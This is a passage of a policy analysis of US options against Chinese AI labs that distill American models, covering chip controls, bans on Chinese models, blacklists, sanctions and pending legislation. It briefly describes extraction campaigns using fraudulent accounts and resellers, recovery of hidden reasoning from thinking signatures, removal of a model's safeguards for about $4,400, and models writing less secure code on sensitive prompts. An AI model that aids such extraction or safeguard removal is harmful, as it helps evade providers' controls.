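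The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. Foreign manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea must presume that an order for an advanced processor is for a restricted data center chip, and the rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run several popular models and have begun to power training. A lab could serve its customers on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training, which would partly make up for the loss of rented computing power.

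### Whether controls push China toward self-sufficiency

Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls speed up China's progress toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* reports Nvidia's claim that the controls handed the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Hugging Face offers some support for the argument, observing that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened.

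Supporters of controls can reply that the Chinese government wants self-reliance whatever the United States does. It kept pushing companies away from American chips after the United States began licensing the H200. If China will build its own chip industry anyway, sales of American chips add to its computing power in the meantime without making it dependent.

Rhodium Group's projections compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two US policies. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, it enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

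| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the pace of Chinese production does not depend on US policy, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead whether that production grows slowly or quickly. Critics argue that policy changes the pace. If Chinese production grew slowly under the transactional policy but quickly under the strict one, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both, and about four years of enforcement and lost sales would have produced no lasting advantage.

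That is the worst case for strict controls, and it occurs only if the controls entirely determine the outcome. Even then, the United States would have a much larger lead in 2027, before new Chinese factories could make up the difference. People who expect AI systems to start building their successors soon, as Anthropic does, value those early years highly, while those who expect slower progress have more reason to worry about 2030 and beyond.

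### Whether controls push labs toward distillation

A chip shortage makes American models' answers more valuable to a Chinese lab, because the American company's chips then perform much of the computation that reinforcement learning would otherwise require from the lab's own chips. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged the extraction campaigns that the US government now wants to stop.

Looser controls would not necessarily reduce distillation. A lab with more chips would have less need for answers from American models, but it could also train larger student models and make better use of the answers it collected. Alibaba, one of the richest companies in China and a large user of rented chips, ran the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured.

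Distillation also cannot fully replace chips, since it can save a lab some of the work of reinforcement learning but not the months of training that produce the base model. Moonshot's forecast that its next major model will take twice as long supports this, because the company would have little reason to expect such a delay if Claude's answers could make up for lost computing power.

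## Restricting Chinese models in the US market

The US government could try to punish distillation, or slow the growth of Chinese labs, by closing the US market to their models. The cost to the labs would depend on how much Americans pay them, which is far less than the popularity of their models suggests.

### What a Chinese lab earns abroad

MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and must publish its accounts. Its revenue reached $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

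| MiniMax's revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $8.6 million | $45.7 million | 5.3 times |
| Everywhere else | $21.9 million | $70.8 million | 3.2 times |

MiniMax earns about 61 percent of its revenue outside mainland China. That share is falling, and if revenue in each market kept growing at its current rate for another year, mainland China would become the larger market.

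The breakdown has no separate figure for the United States, but revenue from outside mainland China sets an upper limit. MiniMax keeps about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its services, so losing all its customers outside mainland China would have reduced its gross profit by about $12.7 million over six months. That is about 4 percent of the $297 million it spent on research and development in the same period. Investors pay for most of MiniMax's research, and the greater danger to the company is that they would value it less without a foreign market to grow into.

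Washington will be able to cut off more revenue if sales keep rising. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's annual recurring revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, at $800 million in August. That is about $67 million a month, compared with an average of $19 million in the first half. If the margin and the split between markets stayed the same, the upper limit would rise to about 15 percent of the research budget.

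MiniMax is probably more exposed than most of its rivals. Alibaba, for example, can pay for Qwen out of its shopping and cloud businesses.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese models are doing very well when measured by use instead of revenue. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead the rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The rankings cover users worldwide, so they can't show how much Americans depend on the models.

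The report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, provides some detail. They examined three American companies:

- Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
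- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimates that replacing one of them, which sits inside a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the model.

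Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They downloaded the models' weights for free and pay only for the computers that run them. If Congress had forced both companies to stop using the models, the Chinese labs would have lost two prestigious users but no fees.

The chairmen chose these companies as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such use is. DoorDash counted any model family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, a threshold that small projects could meet. More broadly, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. But a download may lead to a product with millions of users or only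 to a brief experiment.

The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough, and that the models have little American competition. In the latest independent ranking the chairmen reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Washington could also cut off Chinese labs' access to American data-labeling companies, which pay people to write and grade training examples. According to the same investigation, these companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs, a figure the chairmen took from Forbes and did not confirm. If it is roughly right, Chinese labs spend about 16 times as much each year on this legal trade as all of Alibaba's documented use of Claude would have cost at the estimated list price. The government could find and regulate these sellers much more easily than resellers in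 Hong Kong because they are American companies with ordinary invoices. The labs could hire labelers elsewhere, though perhaps not as quickly or with the same expertise.

### Existing bans on government use

Governments have mostly restricted their own use of Chinese AI. In early 2025, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia acted against DeepSeek, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese models, according to LexBlog. One governor's executive order bans DeepSeek from state devices and stops anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

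The broadest federal order came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which used a 2018 supply-chain security law to tell civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains how the law works. A council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and recommends action. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

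DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began in July, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

The reasons DHS gave apply mainly to DeepSeek's own app and website. DeepSeek's servers are in China, it collects personal information when users open accounts, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems. None of this applies to an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. For that use, DHS said only that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, and it did not mention distillation at all.

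The order nevertheless extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies may struggle to apply this provision because it is unclear whether it covers a product built on one of the Qwen models distilled from R1, which contain none of R1's parameters. The order also names only DeepSeek, so a supplier could comply by switching to an Alibaba model.

Contractors have faced similar uncertainty before. After an earlier order against the software company Acronis under the same law, National Law Review warned that contractors could only speculate about what counted as prohibited "use".

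### What the chairmen want to add

Garbarino and Moolenaar would extend the federal ban to every Chinese-developed model and to work done under federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process. A June 2025 bill covered only agencies' own use (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

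The contract rule could affect far more companies than its wording suggests. A defense contractor whose programmers wrote code with Composer 2 might break the rule without knowing that Moonshot had any part in the tool. Large contractors might ban Chinese models company-wide because that is simpler than separating federal work from other work. But it isn't clear that either rule would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

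To make the rules enforceable, the chairmen propose an AI bill of materials, which would list the models in a product and their origins. The list would reveal Chinese models only if suppliers reported them honestly. A supplier could deliberately omit one, and an inspector would then need technical evidence to detect it. Fingerprinting like that which researchers used on resellers can provide some of that evidence, but further training makes a model harder to recognize.

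### What a wider ban could reach

Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can already prohibit dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control, including purchases by private buyers. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies that customers already had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban also affected existing customers. A similar ban on a Chinese language model would do less to stop people who had already downloaded it, because the model keeps working without updates.

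How well a ban would work therefore depends on how a model reaches its users.

| Route to American users | What Washington could do | What the Chinese lab would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app or website | Remove it from app stores and block payments | Subscriptions and user data |
| The lab's paid API | Prohibit purchases | Fees for every token |
| A copy hosted by an American cloud company | Order the company to stop | Usually nothing |
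| Weights on a company's own servers | Prohibit their use and inspect companies | Usually nothing |
| A model inside another company's product | Require disclosure, then prohibit it | Usually nothing |

The first two routes bring the labs money and are the easiest to block. The others are much harder to police, and closing them would mostly deprive Americans of something they get for free.

New license terms may change this. The chairmen note that some new Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so a company the size of Airbnb might have to pay for future versions. If such fees become common, Washington would gain leverage because identifiable American companies would be paying the labs. The labs would also have a reason to behave well enough to keep those customers.

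A ban on the weights themselves would face a legal challenge. The emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order does not let the president regulate imports of informational materials, such as books and films. Federal judges cited that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Developers could argue that the exception also covers a published file of parameters. Congress could pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but free-speech objections would remain.

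### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Garbarino and Moolenaar expect models to be even harder to remove, because anyone can copy a model, rename it and build it into something else.

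The comparison works best for products like Composer 2, whose users did not know which model it used, and less well for companies that know which models they run. Judging by DoorDash's estimate, such a company can probably make most replacements quickly, and the work doesn't involve replacing equipment on cell towers.

In a June 2026 report, CNAS argues that widespread adoption of Chinese models would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage over foreign users. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would hurt companies that rely on regular upgrades. But it could not take back weights already downloaded, so this dependence is weaker than relying on a supplier of chips or medicines. A company that lost access to new Chinese models would have time to switch before its old one became badly outdated.

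The security concerns involve three different risks, and a ban would help with only two:

- User data can reach China through hosted services. Running a model on American servers substantially reduces this risk, as the committees acknowledge, so a ban on hosted services would deal with most of it.
- A model can have flaws that its users don't notice. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a good reason to keep the models out of power grids, whether the flaw is deliberate or an accident of training.
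- Attackers can use a capable open-weight model as a weapon. Someone spent an estimated $4,400 on weakening the safeguards in Zhipu's newest model, and its refusal rate fell from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Attackers will not obey a rule for American businesses, and those abroad can download the model anyway.

### Who would pay for a ban

Much of the harm from a ban would fall on American startups and open-source developers, who often choose Chinese models because they cannot afford closed American ones. Anysphere, for example, used Moonshot's base model to build a product that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Without such a base model, it would have had to train its own, settle for a weaker one or pay its competitors to use theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain customers from a ban, so their views on it deserve some caution.

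Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) make the same point about cost, warning that pressure on DoorDash would raise prices for American companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to China's ruling party and has strong reasons to oppose restrictions, but the chairmen themselves found that no American model offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility, which supports the warning.

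Chinese labs would keep most of what they gain from releasing their weights even if the US restricted their models. *Two Loops*, a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and that data from this use helps improve the next models. Airbnb's private copy of Qwen contributes nothing to that cycle, so removing it would not slow the cycle. The labs would lose some prestige and some outside developers who improve their models, but they could still find both elsewhere.

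A market ban is a weak way to make Chinese labs stop distilling. Blocking their paid services would cost them some revenue and do little harm to Americans. Banning their downloadable weights would cost the labs little and do more harm to Americans, though security concerns may still justify a ban in sensitive systems.

### The White House position of July 2026

The Trump administration seems to have reached a similar view. In early July it was considering limits on companies' use of Chinese models, according to Cooper's Engadget article *CNBC* (2026). Later that month, as it accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, it defended open models and said it objected to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Kratsios, who wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" but that large-scale covert distillation was unacceptable. Treasury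 Secretary Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that crossed the line.

This position protects American developers who distill or share models lawfully, and it directs any punishment at the lab that broke the rules instead of at everyone who downloaded its work. But Kimi K3 is both an open-weight model and, in the administration's view, partly the product of theft. An American startup cannot tell from Kratsios's statement whether the government considers K3 part of the open ecosystem or stolen property. Penalties against Moonshot could also make lawyers nervous about using K3, even if the penalties did not apply to weights already in circulation.

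The distinction between small-scale and industrial distillation is vague too. Axios interprets the administration as objecting to fraudulent accounts, evasion and terms-of-use violations. Those are clearer tests than size, since a company can distill its own model on a large scale without wronging anyone.

### Building an American alternative

The chairmen also recommend competing with Chinese models through a national effort to develop American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the aim as sparing companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) cites Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, as saying the report matters because it shows the danger of not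 competing seriously in this market.

A good American model would avoid most of the problems with a ban. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, so no inspector would have to search their servers, and it could win customers away from Chinese labs in countries where US law does not apply. It would only have to match the best Chinese open-weight models, not the frontier. This looks possible, since Amazon Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by only about three months.

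Money is a bigger obstacle. MiniMax lost $358 million in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $117 million, and the chairmen say state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help keep Chinese labs going. An American company that gave away a comparable model would need another way to pay for it. Amazon can earn money by renting out the computers that run a free model. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to release one, because it would compete with the models they sell. The US government could pay for part of the work or promise to buy services built on the model.

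American open-weight models would also be ideal for Chinese labs to distill, because the labs could see the models' full output probabilities and would not need false accounts or resellers. This would matter little if an American open-weight model were no better than Kimi or GLM, but it limits how far ahead of Chinese models Washington would want one to be.

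## Blacklists, financial sanctions and legal penalties

Blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions let the US government single out the labs that distilled American models without permission, whereas a market ban affects everyone who uses a Chinese model. Officials usually justify such penalties by calling distillation theft. Some of these tools work only if a court or agency would agree that it is theft.

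### Whether unauthorized distillation is theft

A distiller takes only answers that the provider sent, never the model's parameters or source code. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the property rights that an American lab might claim in those answers and finds them all weak. Copyright does not help, because the student model copies none of the teacher's software, and US law gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Patents are a poor fit too, since training on answers does not copy a patented method.

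A trade secret claim is harder to rule out. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. A model's ordinary answers fail this test because anyone with an account can get them. The best precedent for the labs is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that any visitor to a website could request. But the scrapers had allegedly copied much of a proprietary database, and Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to a model's answers.

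He conceded in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence of that. Anthropic supplied some evidence in September, when it reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had turned Claude's thinking signatures back into text. OpenAI described a similar campaign later that month. Both companies hide this reasoning deliberately, and OpenAI's tests suggest that it is valuable to a competitor, so it fits the definition of a trade secret much better than ordinary answers. A lab could reply that the law permits reverse engineering, but the law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and these labs used false accounts. A trade secret claim would cover only the recovered reasoning. Alibaba asked Claude to write out its reasoning as part of a normal answer, and reasoning obtained that way is harder to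 call a secret.

Breach of contract is easier to show, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. But a provider that sues has to prove its losses, and often it was the reseller, not the lab, that accepted the terms. Sokhansanj also warns that the word "theft" has no limit if it covers every breach of a website's terms.

The strongest legal case against the Chinese labs may come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and would concern how they got access to the models rather than what they learned from them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A lab that signs up honestly and then trains on a model's answers is therefore probably not liable. A lab that returns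 through false accounts after a ban, or uses someone else's credentials, is at much greater risk. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

### The charge of double standards

American labs trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without the owners' consent. After Anthropic's February accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk also acknowledged in court that his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that AI companies generally do this to one another. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, called the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught.

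Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* answers that the two practices differ. The Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and what they learned could reach China's military. Copyright owners can also sue American labs in American courts, and some have succeeded. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

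This answer works for the false accounts but not for the word "theft". In the same case, the judge had ruled that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. If a lab may train on a book that someone else owns, it is hard to see why training on an answer that nobody owns would be stealing. Washington would be more convincing abroad if it objected to fraud and security risks without raising the question of ownership.

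### What each instrument requires

The government can act against most of these labs without proving theft. The table compares the tools that analysts have proposed.

| Instrument | Who decides | What they must find | What the target loses | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests | US goods, software and technology under export rules | Anyone in the world who supplies them |
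| Blocking sanctions | The president, then the Treasury | A national emergency, and conduct that fits the president's order | Assets under US jurisdiction and almost all business with Americans | Americans, and foreigners who deal through US banks |
| Investment ban | The Treasury | Work in China's defense or surveillance sectors | American buyers for its traded securities | American investors |
| Pentagon list | The Defense Department | That it is a Chinese military company | Pentagon business | The Pentagon and its contractors |
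| 2022 intellectual property act | The president | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, major trade-secret theft that threatens the US | Whatever at least five of twelve listed sanctions cut off | Mainly Americans |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department, then a court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, or money that US courts can reach | The defendant |

Among the measures that could be used against any of the labs, the Entity List has the lowest standard of proof. The committee needs only "specific and articulable facts" and can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. For a listed company, BIS would require a license for each shipment and would normally refuse it.

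A listing restricts what a company can receive but not what it can sell. If Moonshot were listed, Americans could still pay for Kimi, download its weights and invest in the company. A listing alone would not cut off US access to Chinese labs' models, although Axios suggested in July that it would. It also might not stop an American provider from answering a listed lab's queries, because BIS does not treat that as an export. Chinese labs already needed licenses for advanced chips before any of these accusations. A listing would add controls on ordinary items such as servers and software. It would also add a presumption of denial, which would override the case-by-case review that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 for chips such as the H200.

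### The Affiliates Rule

A listed company can buy through subsidiaries, because a seller may treat each legally separate company as unlisted. The risk intelligence company Kharon has documented Chinese technology firms setting up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing, according to Just Security.

The Affiliates Rule is meant to close this gap by extending a listing to any company in which listed owners together hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a data center business and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the business. A front company with no formal owner in China would escape the rule.

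BIS put the rule into effect in September 2025 and suspended it that November as part of the trade truce with China. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives November 2026 as the end of the pause. The suspension order sets 9 November as the last day, after which the rule applies again unless BIS extends the pause. Whether the rule is in force would greatly change the effect of listing Alibaba, which has hundreds of subsidiaries.

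### Sanctions, investment bans and prosecution

Blocking sanctions are much harsher. The president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and issues an order describing the conduct to punish. The Treasury then names companies or people who fit the description. This freezes their property in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with them. Any company they own at least half of is blocked automatically. If the order allows it, the Treasury can also block foreigners who give them material support, so a data center operator in Johor might have to choose between serving a blocked Chinese lab and keeping access to dollars.

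An existing order on cyberattacks might already cover distillation, but Just Security recommends a new one with milder options instead. For example, the government could forbid American cloud companies to rent a lab computing power for training, but leave the lab's assets unfrozen. It could also block individual researchers or resellers.

The investment ban covers publicly traded securities, which are generally exempt from a January 2025 Treasury rule barring new private American investment in developers of the largest Chinese models. The ban applies only to companies with a link to China's defense or surveillance sectors. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts alone do not prove that DeepSeek worked with the military, because an army can download an open-weight model without the developer's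 help. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence work, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to list the company.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 leaves the president less choice. It requires sanctions on any foreign company the president identifies as having knowingly taken part in or benefited from a serious theft of trade secrets. The government first used the act on 24 February 2026. IAPS recommends assessing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the act, partly because it also covers anyone who gave significant support to the theft, which could include resellers. Just Security would leave the act for later, because using it would mostly duplicate other sanctions and would depend on the unsettled idea that a model's outputs can be trade secrets. The recovered reasoning makes the act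 easier to use than it was in March, when both organizations wrote, but only against labs that recovered some of it.

Prosecution requires the highest standard of proof and has the smallest direct effect, because China will not hand over its engineers. An indictment could still be useful because it would make prosecutors set out evidence in public, including how they connected accounts to named people. Outsiders have seen very little of that evidence so far. Resellers in countries that cooperate with Washington would also be easier to arrest. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS has proposed making it a crime to intentionally distill a model in breach of its terms. That would remove the legal doubt but also turn a private company's terms into criminal law.

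### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April. It would set up a sequence of steps:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies decide which foreign companies have conducted "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes the names of the attackers on a public list for up to five years.
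3. Within 210 days, the Entity List committee votes on whether to add certain companies and their majority-owned affiliates.
4. The president may impose blocking sanctions but does not have to.

Most of these powers already exist. BIS can blacklist a lab now, and the president can declare an emergency. Just Security accepts that the bill is largely procedural but values the public record it would create, including findings about how much each lab relies on distillation, which outsiders have been unable to measure.

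The bill defines an attack broadly. Unauthorized extraction qualifies if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials or violates terms that forbid training on outputs, and officials may infer the purpose of queries from their volume or timing. The bill also counts a foreign company from any country that conducts such an attack as an "entity of concern". A Paris startup that opened one account under its real name and trained a small model on Claude's answers could therefore be put on the public list, while an American company that did the same could not. This difference would strengthen the charge of double standards.

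Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants to protect legitimate research. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes proposals to narrow the bill's definition by requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, but not the startup in Paris.

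As introduced, the bill requires an Entity List vote only on companies that officials identify in routine reviews after the first assessment. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the assessment would be due by 29 June 2027 and the vote by 29 July. If officials used all the time allowed, the vote would cover only one month of new findings and leave out everything labs did in 2025 and 2026. The drafters may have wanted to give labs a last chance to stop. The committee could still list labs for earlier campaigns under its existing powers, but the bill would not require it to decide.

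The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS's follow-up memo, also titled *AI Distillation Attacks*. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment puts Commerce instead of the State Department in charge of the assessment and the public list. Commerce has more expertise in export controls, but it also reportedly delayed the Megaspeed listing.

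The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in a student opinion article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Its most likely route is the annual defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. A separate, milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on defending against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). This resembles another of IAPS's recommendations.

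### The case for escalating in stages

IAPS and Just Security both start from incentives. The labs presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms, but they gained a great deal and risked only their accounts. Better defenses make distillation more expensive without making the lab pay for having tried. Both organizations want the government to add a penalty, and Just Security sets out an order:

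1. BIS puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety.
2. The president issues an IEEPA order that cuts the labs off from American cloud computing and allows sanctions on individuals and resellers. The investment ban and the Pentagon list come in at this stage.
3. If the labs continue, the Treasury blocks them completely and goes after foreign companies that supply them.

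At each stage, the government would tell the labs what they must do to get relief, such as dismantling their false accounts. If it started with full blocking sanctions, it could no longer use them as a threat, and retaliation would be more likely.

IAPS adds that cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment makers learn from a listing that doing business with the lab carries regulatory risk, and that many will avoid the lab even where the law permits the sale. This seems to happen in practice, since Malaysia has advised data centers to avoid listed companies, although the list does not clearly forbid renting them computing power. This informal effect could hurt a lab that depends on foreign data centers more than the legal restrictions do.

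Escalation can change a lab's behavior only if stopping makes a penalty less likely. Let $q_c$ be the chance of a penalty if the lab continues, $q_s$ the chance if it stops, $L$ the harm from the penalty and $G$ the lab's gain from distilling. A lab that weighs these rationally will stop when

$$(q_c - q_s)\,L > G$$

If a Chinese lab expects a 30 percent chance of being added to the Entity List if it keeps distilling American models and a 20 percent chance if it stops, stopping reduces its expected harm by only a tenth of the harm a listing would cause. The rule for removing companies from the list doesn't strengthen the incentive to stop, because a single department can block a removal that the others have promised.

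Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would do much to stop distillation, though he thinks they may work as punishment or as a foreign policy tool. He thinks the government should first study how much distillation contributes. One of his reasons was DeepSeek's small total in Anthropic's February report, which may have been no more than ordinary industry practice. The much larger figure in the September report weakened that example. His broader point still holds because $G$ is unknown, and without it nobody can say how large a penalty would be enough.

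### What happened to SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek

The Commerce Department has put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List before. In October 2019 it listed the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech technology company iFlytek, accusing them of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

The Treasury put SenseTime under the investment ban in December 2021, just as the company was selling shares in Hong Kong. The sale still went ahead, about two weeks late, and raised roughly $740 million, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers. Commerce had blacklisted SenseTime's Beijing unit, and the company told investors the restrictions did not apply to the rest of the group. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had obtained restricted chips through subsidiaries. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion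 in 2023, but Chinese cities were also spending less on surveillance. SenseTime has since moved into large language models, and Anthropic caught it using Claude to write distillation software almost seven years after the Commerce blacklisting.

Megvii did worse. It had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong two months before it was blacklisted, and it let the application lapse. It applied in Shanghai in 2021, waited more than three years and withdrew in November 2024. The blacklisting clearly hurt the Hong Kong sale, because it alarmed investors and banks while the application was pending. It had less to do with the failure in Shanghai, where American investors mattered little and Megvii's losses were a separate problem. Megvii's co-founder Yin Qi became chairman of StepFun, one of the six companies in the September advisory, in January 2026, so some of Megvii's talent went to a lab that was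 not blacklisted.

iFlytek already traded in Shenzhen and got most of its business in China. Its revenue rose from 10.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 23.3 billion in 2024. The Financial Times reported that it had rented Nvidia A100 chips after losing the right to buy them. It later turned to Huawei and trained its Spark language models on Huawei's chips.

None of the three collapsed. The main damage was to Megvii's access to foreign capital. A company with Chinese customers and investors could absorb the loss of American suppliers. The listings also came three years before the United States restricted advanced AI chips for all of China, so they are weak evidence of how a large language model developer would cope.

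### Zhipu after January 2025

Zhipu, now Z.ai, is a much closer precedent. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization through AI. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu had no trouble raising money after it was added to the Entity List. Within about two months, funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had agreed to invest roughly 1.8 billion yuan. On 8 January 2026 Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, went public the next day and raised about $620 million. On their first day of trading, Zhipu's shares rose 13 percent and MiniMax's more than doubled. Zhipu's smaller rise may be partly due to its place on the Entity List, but the two companies also have different products and MiniMax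 sells more abroad.

Zhipu also continued to release strong models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. It trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips, but it was short of computing power and limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access threatened to delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that Zhipu's plans for that model still depended on data centers abroad. If so, almost two years on the Entity List had not cut the company off from rented chips.

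The listing did not stop Zhipu from using American models either. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to the company took place in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after the listing.

This result is evidence against expecting a listing to stop distillation, but it does not refute the case for escalation. Commerce listed Zhipu over military work and never offered to remove it from the list if it stopped distilling. In the formula, a lab already on the list faces the same listing whether it continues or stops, so $q_c - q_s$ is zero. To influence Zhipu now, Washington would have to threaten harsher sanctions or credibly offer to remove it from the list.

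It is harder to tell from this case whether the listing slowed Zhipu down. The chip controls left its rivals short of chips too, and nobody knows what Zhipu would have built without the listing. Any effect was too small to push Zhipu out of the leading group.

### Which labs have most to lose

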